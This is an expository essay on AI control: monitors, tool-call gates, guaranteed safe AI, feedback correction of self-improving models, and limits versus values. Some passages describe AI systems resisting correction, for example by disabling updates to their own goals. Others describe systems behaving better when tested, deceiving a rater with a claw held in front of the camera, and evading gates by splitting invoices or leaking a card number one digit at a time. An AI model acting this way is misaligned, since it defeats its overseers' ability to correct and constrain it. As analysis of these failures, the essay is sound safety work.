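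A violation of "Never deploy without approval" can be identified the moment it happens, but a violation of "Every customer who pays is eventually served" can't, because however long a customer has waited, the service may still come. A monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The rule that the calendar agent must send notices has the same weakness, because the agent may stop acting.

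The release supervisor guarantees that the agent always has some way to finish, but not that it will finish. Gu and Zhu prove that the agent finishes with probability one if, among other conditions, it always has some chance of proposing each permitted action. An agent that repeats one refused call forever doesn't meet this condition.

Adding a deadline helps only in some cases. "Serve the customer within ten seconds" is a safety property, since the rule is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time. Schneider points out that if the limit is ten steps instead, the monitor can stop the program before the eleventh.

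*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham did for events. A monitor can enforce a three-minute ban on logging in after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three minutes, because the violation occurs when time passes, which the monitor can't prevent.

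Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor that may hold actions back and insert them later can also enforce some "eventually" rules. For example, suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor holds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then carries out both. If the program never issues the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

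Ray shows that this doesn't work for a gate that must immediately allow or refuse each irreversible tool call. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it may be blocking an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate replace the payment with another action doesn't let it enforce any more rules. Delaying the payment often won't work either, since an agent may need to see that the payment succeeded before confirming it.

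Engineers can also give a supervisor the power to force events. Tong and Cai study supervisors whose forced events happen before any others can, including uncontrollable ones. An emergency shutdown and the automatic fly-up of an F-16 both work this way. A factory supervisor could safely allow loading while the buffer was full if it could force the buffer to unload before the machine finished. Similarly, a gate that could send the calendar notices itself wouldn't have to rely on the agent, but its designers would have to specify the notices' contents.

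## Proposals to treat the alignment of general AI as a control problem

The release supervisor could rely on a model with 20 places and 18 transitions. Nobody can draw such a model for a general AI system, which might do almost any kind of intellectual work for anyone. Three proposals still apply control theory to such systems. Elija Perrier, of the University of Technology Sydney, wants to train and steer AI models with control theory's standard equations. David Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI system's actions to be proven safe before it takes them. Rohin Shah and Beren Millidge would keep correcting an AI system instead of trying to give it exactly the right values at the start.

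### Perrier's ten layers

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, identifies two gaps in alignment research. Much of it consists of observations about particular language models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also have no shared map of where in an AI system each safety method acts and how the methods affect each other. Perrier offers control theory for the lack of formal results, and for the missing map an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers. Each layer has its own state, measurements and controls:

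| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Adjusting a chip's voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Running an agent in a closed environment |
| 3. AI framework | Capping the size of training updates |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing less important connections |
| 5. Training process | Filtering the training data |
| 6. Behavioural output | Blocking harmful replies |
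| 7. Interpretability | Changing internal signals that researchers have linked to a behaviour |
| 8. Safety and alignment | Learning a reward from human preferences |
| 9. Multi-agent | Rules for communication between AI systems |
| 10. Society | Regulation |

A gate on tool calls would probably belong to layer 6, and BarrierSteer, which corrects a language model's hidden state, to layer 7.

The layers depend on each other, so bad training data at layer 5 can undermine a good output filter at layer 6. Perrier therefore wants each layer to come with a guarantee that the layer above can rely on, such as a bound on the probability of failure. Car makers already work this way. If the brakes have a guaranteed deceleration, the designers of the safety filter can use that number without studying the brakes.

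AI systems can also affect each other. Perrier models them as players in a game and looks for an equilibrium, in which no system can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the equilibrium is harmful, designers can change the rewards, limit communication or restrict the actions open to each system. He acknowledges that the equations can be very hard to solve.

### Holding a safety score at its target

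Perrier's toy model covers the link between training (layer 5) and behaviour (layer 6). Training adjusts a language model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Let w be the list of all the weights. Each training step subtracts an update u, and some random noise ξ comes in because each step uses only a sample of the data:

next w = w − u + ξ

A safety score y, for example for toxicity, is a weighted sum of these numbers plus measurement noise v:

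y = c·w + v

The list c, called the read-out, gives the contribution of each weight to the score. The controller should hold y near a target y*.

Perrier chooses the updates with a standard method that minimises a weighted total of the squared distance between w and some target weights w* and the squared size of the updates. If a model has a single weight and the squared update counts twice as much as the squared distance, the best rule removes half of the remaining distance at each step. If w starts at 10 and the target is 2, w moves to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. With c = 3, the score falls from 30 to 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 and eventually settles at 6.

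The rule printed in the paper leaves out the target, an omission that is easy to repair. Its updates are proportional to w instead of w − w*, so in this example the weight would go to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on toward 0, whatever the target was.

The model also assumes that the controller can't read the weights once the language model is in use. A *Kalman filter* estimates them from the scores. It predicts each score and then corrects its estimate of the weights by a share of the prediction error. The controller uses these estimates in place of the true weights, and a theorem guarantees that this combination of filter and controller has the lowest expected cost.

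But a single score gives little information about many weights. If there are two weights and c is (1, 1), the weights (1, 1) and (100, −98) both give a score of 2. Further readings don't help, because c stays the same. If the training noise affects both weights, uncertainty about their difference, which the score doesn't measure, keeps growing, so the filter never reaches the steady state that Perrier's solution assumes. The controller can still hold the score at its target, but it can't hold the individual weights steady.

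The toy model assumes three things that nobody knows about a real language model. First, it assumes a known read-out, which is the formula for how behaviour depends on the weights, and treats the weights as unknown. Real developers have the exact weights in a file but no such formula. Second, it assumes that the target weights are known, but a developer who knew them could simply load them. Third, it assumes that the score measures what matters. If a toxicity classifier gives a good score to politely worded instructions for fraud, the controller will keep the score on target while the language model helps fraudsters.

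Perrier's example is a toxicity score that should stay below a threshold, but the cost function is the squared distance from the target. It therefore penalizes a score 0.1 below the target as much as one 0.1 above it, and the controller will leave the score somewhat above the target if lowering it takes large updates. This is a penalty in Ramirez and colleagues' sense, not a constraint. The proposal is closer to value specification than the safety filters for cars and aircraft are.

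Perrier anticipates the objection that AI models are too complex for these methods. He replies that engineers developed robust and stochastic control for systems they only partly understand, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. This worked for the car whose brakes delivered between 5 and 7 m/s² because engineers can find that range by testing the brakes, but nobody can yet give such a range for the effect of billions of weights on honesty.

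Another objection is that an AI system may exploit a badly chosen measure. Perrier answers that every method based on optimisation has this problem, and that control theory at least offers ways to plan for the worst case. That's fair, but a worst-case calculation covers only the errors its designers thought to include. His paper argues a position and uses the toy model as an illustration, so it doesn't test whether the approach works on a language model. The stack may still be useful as a checklist, since it requires researchers to state what they measure and what they can change.

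### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

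The release agent had all three on a small scale. The Petri net was its world model, the rules on approvals and freezes were its specification, and the backward calculation served as its verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to build the same three components for far more capable systems in far more complex environments.

The specifications in these proposals can be rewards or utility functions, but usually are not. A specification might forbid an AI system from communicating outside certain channels, copying itself to other computers or changing its own code. It can also set a limit on risk, such as one catastrophe in a thousand years. If the system takes 1,000 consequential actions a year and the risk is spread evenly over them, each action is allowed a risk of at most one in a million.

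Finding a proof is often much harder than checking it. Engineers may struggle to find a barrier function for a new machine, but to check one they only have to confirm that an inequality holds in every state. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, and a small, trusted program can check it. If a full proof can't be found, the program can accept a proof of a weaker claim, such as that the probability of a violation stays below a limit.

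The world model doesn't have to be the one the AI system uses, so developers don't need to understand what happens inside the system. In principle, the proof would hold even if the system were trying to deceive them.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, began a programme on this approach in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, has succeeded him.

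According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that lets an output through only if it comes with the required proof.

ARIA changed the plan because AI progressed faster than it had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA had reserved £18 million to develop specialised AI for the programme, but he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA cancelled that work and put the money into mathematical tools.

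ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. It explains that progress had "falsified" the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann thought international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

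ARIA's programme has so far produced mainly theory and groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 7 have closed and 15 are still active. It wants them to produce one dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In an application project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. HASH is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA gives no measured results.

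The next demonstrations concern software. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each system they build. An earlier call of this kind closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners.

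An American military research programme called HACMS is a precedent for this. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, and ARIA expects AI to do much of that work.

This change matters for alignment because the original proposal would check what an AI system does, while the current programme mainly checks what it builds. A proof that a firewall blocks certain attacks is valid whoever wrote the firewall, but it doesn't limit anything else the AI system does. Ammann still hopes to cover physical systems later, using Sha's Simplex design, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together meet a specification.

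### Modelling people, biology and society

Engineers can describe a firewall exactly, but the original ambition would also require models of whatever a general AI system might affect, including people's minds. One critic asked what specification would let an AI system radically change someone's ideas without driving that person insane. Banning all influence would rule out teaching, and to ban only harmful influence, the specification would have to define harm. The critic expected a workable specification to be about as hard to find as a full statement of human values.

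With diseases and economies, the specification can be simple and the model still inadequate. Suppose an AI system plans the response to an epidemic, and the specification allows at most 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. There are now 100 cases, and under the proposed plan each person will infect between 0.8 and 1.5 others. The number of new cases in the tenth round is then between

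100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 and 100 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 5,767

A verifier that must allow for the whole range has to reject the plan, even if the plan would probably work. Uncertainty about the car's brakes added only 15 m to its safe distance, because braking doesn't compound the error.

Ammann accepts part of this criticism. She writes that verification of models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about how a disease spreads.

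Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that many valuable tasks don't require a model of the mind. One of them suggested robots that install solar panels without injuring animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. This approach narrows the task, as does replacing a general office assistant with several narrow agents. The same defender conceded that very capable general-purpose chatbots would not be safe until researchers had worked out how to specify values.

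They also argue that a world model need not be exact. Engineers verify aircraft controllers with approximate models, and conservative models can allow for more disturbance than anyone expects. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch the system to a safe mode if they disagree. This helps if the disagreement appears before the harm is done, as it might with a drifting robot but perhaps not with a slow change in public opinion.

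Under a probabilistic specification, the epidemic plan may be acceptable if the verifier can show that the infection rate has only a 1% chance of being high enough to break the limit. But the 1% has to come from a model too, probably one fitted to earlier epidemics, and a new virus may behave differently. As with Tripathi and colleagues' gate, the proof doesn't cover the chance that the facts it relies on are wrong.

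Caution can also rule out almost every plan. If nobody is sure which specification is right, a careful system may have to satisfy many candidates at once. If there are 20 independent candidates and each permits 80% of all plans, only about 1% of plans satisfy all of them. The critic feared that such a system would do nothing or would lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful. The defender agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail, which is at least a safe failure while nobody depends on the system.

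### Correction instead of a perfect start

Shah and Millidge expect any plan that developers complete in advance to go wrong. Shah compares such a plan to open-loop control, such as programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors.

Shah compares human feedback to the sensor in a control system. New technology will change what people want in ways nobody can foresee, so he argues that any alignment proposal needs a way to get information about what people want in radically different circumstances. This doesn't require a person to steer the AI system every few seconds.

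In February 2025, Millidge applied the idea to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each version of an AI system develops a better one. Many alignment researchers had concluded that developers must give the first version exactly the right values and hope those values survive every later change. Millidge agrees that this would fail, and compares it to trying to reach Mars by aiming a rocket perfectly at launch and never adjusting its course.

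His plan starts with a model that is already fairly well aligned. After each round of self-improvement, developers would measure how far the new version had moved from the target and then correct it, for example by training it further or changing its internal signals. As long as the deviation stays small, rough models and simple controllers should be enough, just as a thermostat can hold a room's temperature without a model of the air currents.

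In such a loop, developers must be able to observe the error, they must correct it faster than it grows, and the correction must still have the intended effect.

### When the correction comes one cycle late

Suppose that an AI system's deviation from its target doubles with each round of self-improvement unless developers correct it:

next deviation = 2 × deviation − correction

If they measure each version at once and apply a correction of twice its deviation, the deviation is gone in the next cycle. Now suppose that the evaluation takes a full cycle, so each correction is based on the version before. Starting from a deviation of 1, the results are:

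| Cycle | No correction | Prompt, 2 × deviation | Late, 2 × previous deviation | Late, 1 × previous deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | −4 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | −8 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 0 | −8 | 7 |
| 7 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 0 | 16 | 9 |

The strong late correction overshoots because it responds to a deviation that has already changed, and the weaker one never catches up. No other multiple of the previous deviation works either, because late corrections of this type stop working once the deviation doubles each cycle. If the deviation grew by only half each cycle, a late correction of 0.6 times the previous deviation would bring it down to zero.

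Millidge mentions a common remedy for delay, which is to respond to the error's trend as well as its size. This can work in this example. If the correction is 4/3 of the latest available reading minus 8/27 of the one before it, the deviation peaks at about 3 and then slowly shrinks. But the method fails if the deviation grows by a factor of more than about 2.04 per cycle instead of 2. A controller that predicts the present deviation from the last reading and its own last correction tolerates true growth factors between 1.5 and 2.33. So Millidge's point that rough models are good enough holds for slow errors, but becomes weaker as errors grow faster and measurements arrive later.

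His main remedy is for developers to pause the process after each round until they have tested and corrected the new version. The deviation can't grow during the pause, and the prompt correction in the table applies. He notes that pausing is easier with software than with a physical system, which keeps moving whatever the controller does. He also expects rounds that involve retraining to take weeks or months, which would leave time for people to take part.

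Anyone who expects self-improvement within hours will doubt that this condition holds, unless developers pause after each round. Competition may make pausing difficult. Millidge himself considers a halt to AI progress very unlikely because companies have invested so much. Such pauses are much shorter than a halt, but a company that skips them still gains time on its competitors.

### Whether developers can see the error

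Millidge argues that developers can in theory observe almost everything about an AI system, because they have its weights, internal signals and code. He adds that using this access fully will probably take significant advances in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their output. Until then, developers depend largely on behavioural tests, which have the same weakness as Perrier's single score.

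Tests might measure honesty well but miss a tendency to acquire resources. If this tendency starts at a thousandth of the tolerable level and doubles each cycle, it passes that level in the tenth cycle, while the honesty score remains perfect. Millidge therefore wants many independent tests. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a room's temperature does not change because a thermostat is measuring it.

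Shah raises two doubts about this condition. The first is that people may be unable to judge the actions of a system that far outthinks them, but he is fairly optimistic about this because AI tools could help them understand what they have to judge. His more serious doubt is that people don't fully know what they want. A driver knows the way to Los Angeles, so the error is the distance from the road. In alignment, people are still working out the destination, and an AI system could influence their decision. If it persuades them to want whatever it is already doing, the measured error falls to zero without any change in the system. The critic who asked about radical changes of mind has the same doubt, because someone who can't tell good influence from bad can't measure the error either.

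### Whether corrections still work

Millidge requires at minimum that a correction push in the right direction. A driver can steer with a dial marked "left" if turning it further takes the car further left, even without knowing by how much. If the dial works backwards, feedback increases the error. In the example above, a prompt correction with the wrong sign would quadruple each deviation instead of removing it.

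Further training usually changes behaviour in the intended direction in the cases it covers, but it can have unexpected effects in other cases. One known risk Perrier lists is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely.

The AI system could also interfere with the correction. Shah considers a system that maximises its current estimate of what people want and updates this estimate from their feedback. Any later change to the estimate would make the future worse as judged by the current one, so the system would have reason to disable the updates. He considers this problem unsolved for the most obvious design.

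Millidge answers that a well-aligned system has the goal of staying aligned, so it will help with the correction or at least not resist it. This is plausible for small deviations, but it also implies that beyond some deviation the system no longer cooperates and correction fails. In control theory terms, the safe set contains the versions that developers can still correct, and nobody knows where its boundary is.

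Developers could still borrow a fallback policy from Simplex without knowing the edge. They could keep the last version that passed every test and return to it whenever a successor fails. This doesn't depend on the successor's cooperation, as long as the successor runs in a closed environment during the tests and can't alter the stored version or the tests. Developers would also have to judge each version against the original target. If each version is allowed to score one point lower than the last on a 100-point test, the score can fall by 50 points over 50 rounds without a failed check.

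## Whether limits on action can replace values

To correct an AI system, people need to know what they want it to aim for, and Shah doubts that they fully do. Limits on action seem to avoid this problem. A payment agent can follow a rule to keep $20,000 in the account even if nobody has worked out what the firm values. If such limits were good enough, developers might not have to give an agent values.

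### What limits have in their favour

A limit usually needs less information than a full account of values. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) compares two ways to program a car for the rare case when it can't avoid every collision. One is to estimate the injuries from each possible collision and choose the least harmful. This takes a great deal of data on past crashes, and the car has to recognise details such as whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. In an example from N. J. Goodall, the car steers towards the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This gives riders a reason not to wear helmets.

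The second way is a short list of rules in order of priority. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule, and it should not hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break one of the first two. The rules only require the car to sort objects into categories, which Gerdes and Thornton thought existing sensors could do, though with some errors. They accept that the rules will sometimes give a worse result, for example when the car wrecks expensive property to avoid bruising a pedestrian.

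People can also inspect a limit and test it before use. When Yu and colleagues replayed a compiled rule over old conversations, they found that it would have blocked nearly every legitimate payment request. Nobody can yet examine a trained model's values this way. The people responsible for a limit can also change it easily. A firm can raise its limit per invoice from $10,000 to $15,000 by editing one number, while changing a model's values takes further training, which may affect its other behaviour.

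Finally, a limit works whatever the agent wants, as long as enforcement doesn't fail. The same gate restrains an honest payment agent, a confused one and one that an attacker has taken over. Training an agent to have good values offers no such protection if the training goes wrong. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo give the example of developers who reward an agent for following instructions in a virtual world full of traps. An agent that avoids traps to finish its task earns about the same reward as one that values its own survival, so the developers can't be sure which they have trained.

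### Values in the choice of limits

Even with limits on an agent's actions, somebody has to decide which failures count, how much risk to accept and what happens when the agent reaches a limit. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, argues that any guardrail that blocks actions because of predicted harm has to balance false alarms against rare disasters, and that this choice is "inherently value-laden".

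A small calculation shows why. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, H the harm of a disaster and p the gate's estimate of the probability that an action leads to one. If blocking prevents the disaster, it is the better choice on average when

p·H > (1 − p)·C

If the disaster is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should block any action with a risk above about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. A firm that sets its gate to 1% has therefore judged, intentionally or not, that the disaster is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

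Duffey proposes to simulate each policy many times before allowing it. A policy is admissible if its estimated chance of violating a constraint is at most ε and its average loss in the worst cases (the conditional value at risk) is at most κ. Only admissible policies are then compared on average performance.

In his example, conditions start out normal and have a 2% chance at each of 20 steps of turning bad for good. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn. A run violates the constraint if its total is −40 or lower. The results of 200,000 simulated runs per policy are:

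| Measure | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Runs that violate the constraint | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

Duffey rejects the aggressive policy but gives no values for ε and κ. Judged on violations alone, only the cautious policy passes if ε is 5%, both pass if it is 10%, and neither passes if it is 1%.

The decision in the example also looks easy because the cautious policy scores slightly better on average. If the aggressive policy earned 1.3 points per normal step, it would average about 10.4 points per run, against 8.9 for the cautious policy, and would still violate the constraint in about 7.8% of runs. The firm would then have to decide whether an extra 1.5 points per run is worth nearly four times as many violations, and it could not settle that by simulation.

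### Constraint or cost

Treating a rule as a constraint or as a cost is also an ethical choice. Gerdes and Thornton compare constraints to moral duties, which hold regardless of the consequences, and costs to moral theories that judge an act by its results.

"Specifying Permitted Actions for AI Agents" describes a simulation of a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. If the program treats the lane boundaries as constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, so the drivers behind it face a larger obstacle. If crossing a boundary is only a cost, the car can drive around, and a separate constraint against collisions keeps it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. Where the car can't see far enough ahead, the designers can keep the cost of entering the other lane high and let the car use the shoulder instead.

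Human drivers mostly treat traffic law as a cost. They roll through stop signs and drive a little over the speed limit. Google's self-driving cars at first had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for everyone else to stop. Gerdes and Thornton find a robot that systematically bends the law "somewhat unsettling", but they suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic rules as costs as a starting point.

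Constraints can also conflict, and the car still has to do something when every available action breaks at least one of them. Engineers usually prepare for this by giving each constraint a very high penalty that applies only in such cases. The sizes of these penalties determine which constraint the car breaks, so a system of strict rules can still contain a ranking of harms.

Choosing the fallback involves a similar judgement. Every self-driving car that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver. They question whether a car that predicts a crash should hand control to a driver who may have been busy with something else.

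Defenders of limits can accept all of this and reply that the choices are explicit and that someone is accountable for them. Duffey calls the thresholds institutional decisions and wants institutions to test how much the set of admissible policies changes when a threshold moves. Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users will discuss priorities more openly once the priorities are written as costs and constraints.

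Society has also settled some of these questions. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) examines situations in which mobility, safety and the traffic code conflict. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, co-author Gerdes explains that he finds the answer in traffic law and in how courts interpret it.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. The limits for the calendar agent came from an analysis of what people value, and the safe distance for cars depends on what carmakers and regulators consider reasonable. The people who write the limits still need values, even if the agent can do without them. If those people bear little of the risk, making their choices explicit may not help much.

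### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Tallinn and Ngo observe that people use ordinary software through a fixed set of functions, and argue that no such set can cover everything a general AI system could do. People will therefore give these systems tasks in everyday language, as they do with colleagues, and the systems will have to infer from context what each task includes. A request to arrange a trip to Lisbon covers booking a flight and probably a hotel, but it is less clear whether it covers cancelling a meeting that clashes with the flight.

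Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, describes four ways in which a self-driving car might respond to the command "Please stop the car!" Each requires the car to understand more than the one before:

| Type of control | What the car does | What it has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The command |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Where stopping is safe |
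| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop | Why the passenger probably wants to stop |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for a command | What is good for the passenger |

A limit can turn explicit control into something close to implicit control. If the car is told to stop but may not stop in a traffic lane, it has to find the shoulder, which requires no model of the passenger. Requiring the car to act only on a command also rules out the unrequested trip to the gym. But the car can't infer from a list of permitted stopping places that the passenger needs a toilet. Limits can therefore exclude the worst interpretations of a command, but to find the best one, the car needs some understanding of what people want.

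Yampolskiy thinks that none of the four types of control is satisfactory. People who keep control may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the machine decides what is best, people are no longer in control. He concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. But *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Brcic, marks the proof as not rigorous and as holding only under degenerate conditions.

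Tallinn and Ngo propose a compromise they call supervised delegation. The AI system works flexibly on whatever people ask it to do, but has no lasting goals of its own outside those tasks. It doesn't do its users unrequested favours or stop them from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo consider this an advantage, because a clear boundary is easier to train and helps prevent a gradual slide into full autonomy.

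Users would report when the system had exceeded its task, and developers would use these reports in training to penalise unrequested actions, even helpful ones. Users can recognise an unrequested action much more easily than they can judge its long-term consequences. A traveller can see at once that the agent cancelled a meeting without being asked, but may not find out for months whether this lost the firm a client.

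Supervised delegation is only partly a limit of the kind placed on cars and payment agents, because no separate program enforces it. The system stays within its task only if training has given it that goal. Training on people's judgements can fail. In an experiment that Tallinn and Ngo cite, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to do so. They expect such deception to become harder to detect as AI systems improve. A gate on tool calls can still block the most dangerous actions, however the agent interprets its task.

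### The nearest permitted substitute

A third objection is that if designers forbid the best way to reach a goal, an agent that is good at finding other ways will look for the next best, which is often very similar. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the developers add a 100-point penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, which they also penalise, and then to inventing a new drug. After further patches, it plans a separate machine to administer the heroin, then considers paying people to do it, then plans an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch seems to solve the problem until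 the system's abilities grow again. Eventually it finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then the developers can no longer change its goal.

This pattern is likely under three conditions:

- The system searches for whatever leads to its goal. An option similar to the forbidden one will often lead there too.
- The designers can't list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses they can, because there are only nine squares to check.
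- The designers haven't fully defined what they want. A chess program needs no patches against bad moves, because the rules define checkmate completely.

Making a ban absolute prevents an AI agent from accepting a penalty for the sake of a larger gain, but the agent can still choose options just outside the ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes this problem for an AI system that maximises a reward subject to constraints.

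Suppose the invoice agent is trying to get the early-payment discount on a $30,000 bill but may pay at most $10,000 per invoice. It can ask the supplier to send three invoices for $10,000 each. Each is within the limit, and the total is below the $40,000 allowed per day. Similarly, according to Arbital, when a government bans a profitable practice, companies often switch to the closest one that the letter of the law allows.

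One reply, which Arbital also recommends, is to give the agent a short list of permitted actions instead of a list of forbidden ones. An agent limited only by bans may do anything nobody thought to ban, whereas one limited to permitted actions may do nothing new until someone adds it to the list. The list therefore doesn't grow just because the agent becomes more capable.

This helps, but the invoice agent already had a list of approved suppliers and could still split the bill. Its designers would have to shorten the list further, for example by removing its permission to write to suppliers. A short list is also of little use if one entry is very broad. For example, an agent that may run any program has nearly as many options as one with no list.

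The other reply is to weaken the optimisation. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry argues that people who want something they can't define should build a system that doesn't maximise any explicit definition of it. The entry's author suspects that such systems would end up maximising something anyway.

An agent could also choose at random among good plans instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans an ordinary employee might suggest is harmful, and the harmful ones score highest. An agent that considers them all and takes the highest-scoring one will choose a harmful plan. If it picks at random from the top tenth, at most 1% of the plans it picks from are harmful, so its chance of choosing one is at most 1%. The agent gives up some performance, and the remaining risk accumulates. Over 100 independent decisions at 1% each, the chance of choosing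 at least one harmful plan is about 63%.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can also cause harm through a series of individually harmless actions. For example, a gate might block any email that contains a 16-digit card number, but an agent could send one digit in each of 16 emails.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes to limit the number of steps an agent may take on its own. He assumes that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, and that a few harmless actions in a row add little risk. But nobody can be sure that the risk stays low over thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised for some goal. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very low risk, regulators would allow T steps, after which the agent has to consult a person. Developers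 would submit a list of the agent's possible actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. They could count only steps that affect the outside world, such as calls to other programs, and not internal reasoning.

The usual reply is that a gate can track state. The invoice agent's daily total does this, and the release supervisor tracks unused approvals. An email gate could record which digits the agent has already sent and to whom.

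Osogami doesn't think this works for the risks that concern him most, human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. In an open-ended environment, nobody knows which facts to monitor, and many can't be observed. An agent's own actions, by contrast, are easy to record.

Tracking works only if someone has thought of the quantity in which the harm builds up. A step limit doesn't require this, but it is crude. Leaking the card number takes 16 steps, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also block a harmless check of a warehouse's stock, which might take 10,000.

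The evidence would also be hard to collect. An agent with 10 possible actions can produce 10¹⁶ different sequences of 16 steps, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million sequences is harmful, they would need to test about three million and find no harm in any of them. The tested sequences would have to resemble those that a capable agent would choose.

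Stopping for a person helps only if that person reviews the whole sequence of steps, not just the next one. Tallinn and Ngo expect competition to work against such stops, because an AI system that doesn't have to wait for people is faster. Osogami also has no solution for harm that several agents jointly cause without coordinating.

This case offers a good argument for values. An agent that cared about the cardholder's privacy would not send the digits, even if no rule forbade it. But the agent would have to recognise the harm, which can be difficult if 16 different agents each send one digit.

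### Requisite variety

The last objection is that a simple overseer can't control a more complex system. It draws on the *law of requisite variety*, which W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, published in 1956.

Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses. Suppose also that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes is at least

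D / R

The proof is that a regulator with 3 responses to 12 disturbances has to use the same response for at least 4 of them, and those 4 lead to 4 different outcomes. The regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as disturbances if only one outcome is acceptable, and at least a quarter as many if four are.

This seems to rule out people controlling a highly capable AI system, since the system can do far more things than they have responses for. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results lists the law as proven under perfect information and infinite speed. Real overseers know less and react more slowly, so they can only do worse.

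But the law's second assumption doesn't hold for a gate. When a gate refuses a tool call, nothing happens, so the outcome is the same whatever the call was. A gate with only two responses, allow and refuse, can therefore prevent all harm from a million different tool calls by refusing every one.

The law matters more when refusing is itself harmful, as it is for a car heading towards an obstacle. The fallback has to suit the situation, so the variety of situations matters again. For example, one manoeuvre is enough to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground, but the companion system for mid-air collisions chooses among nine.

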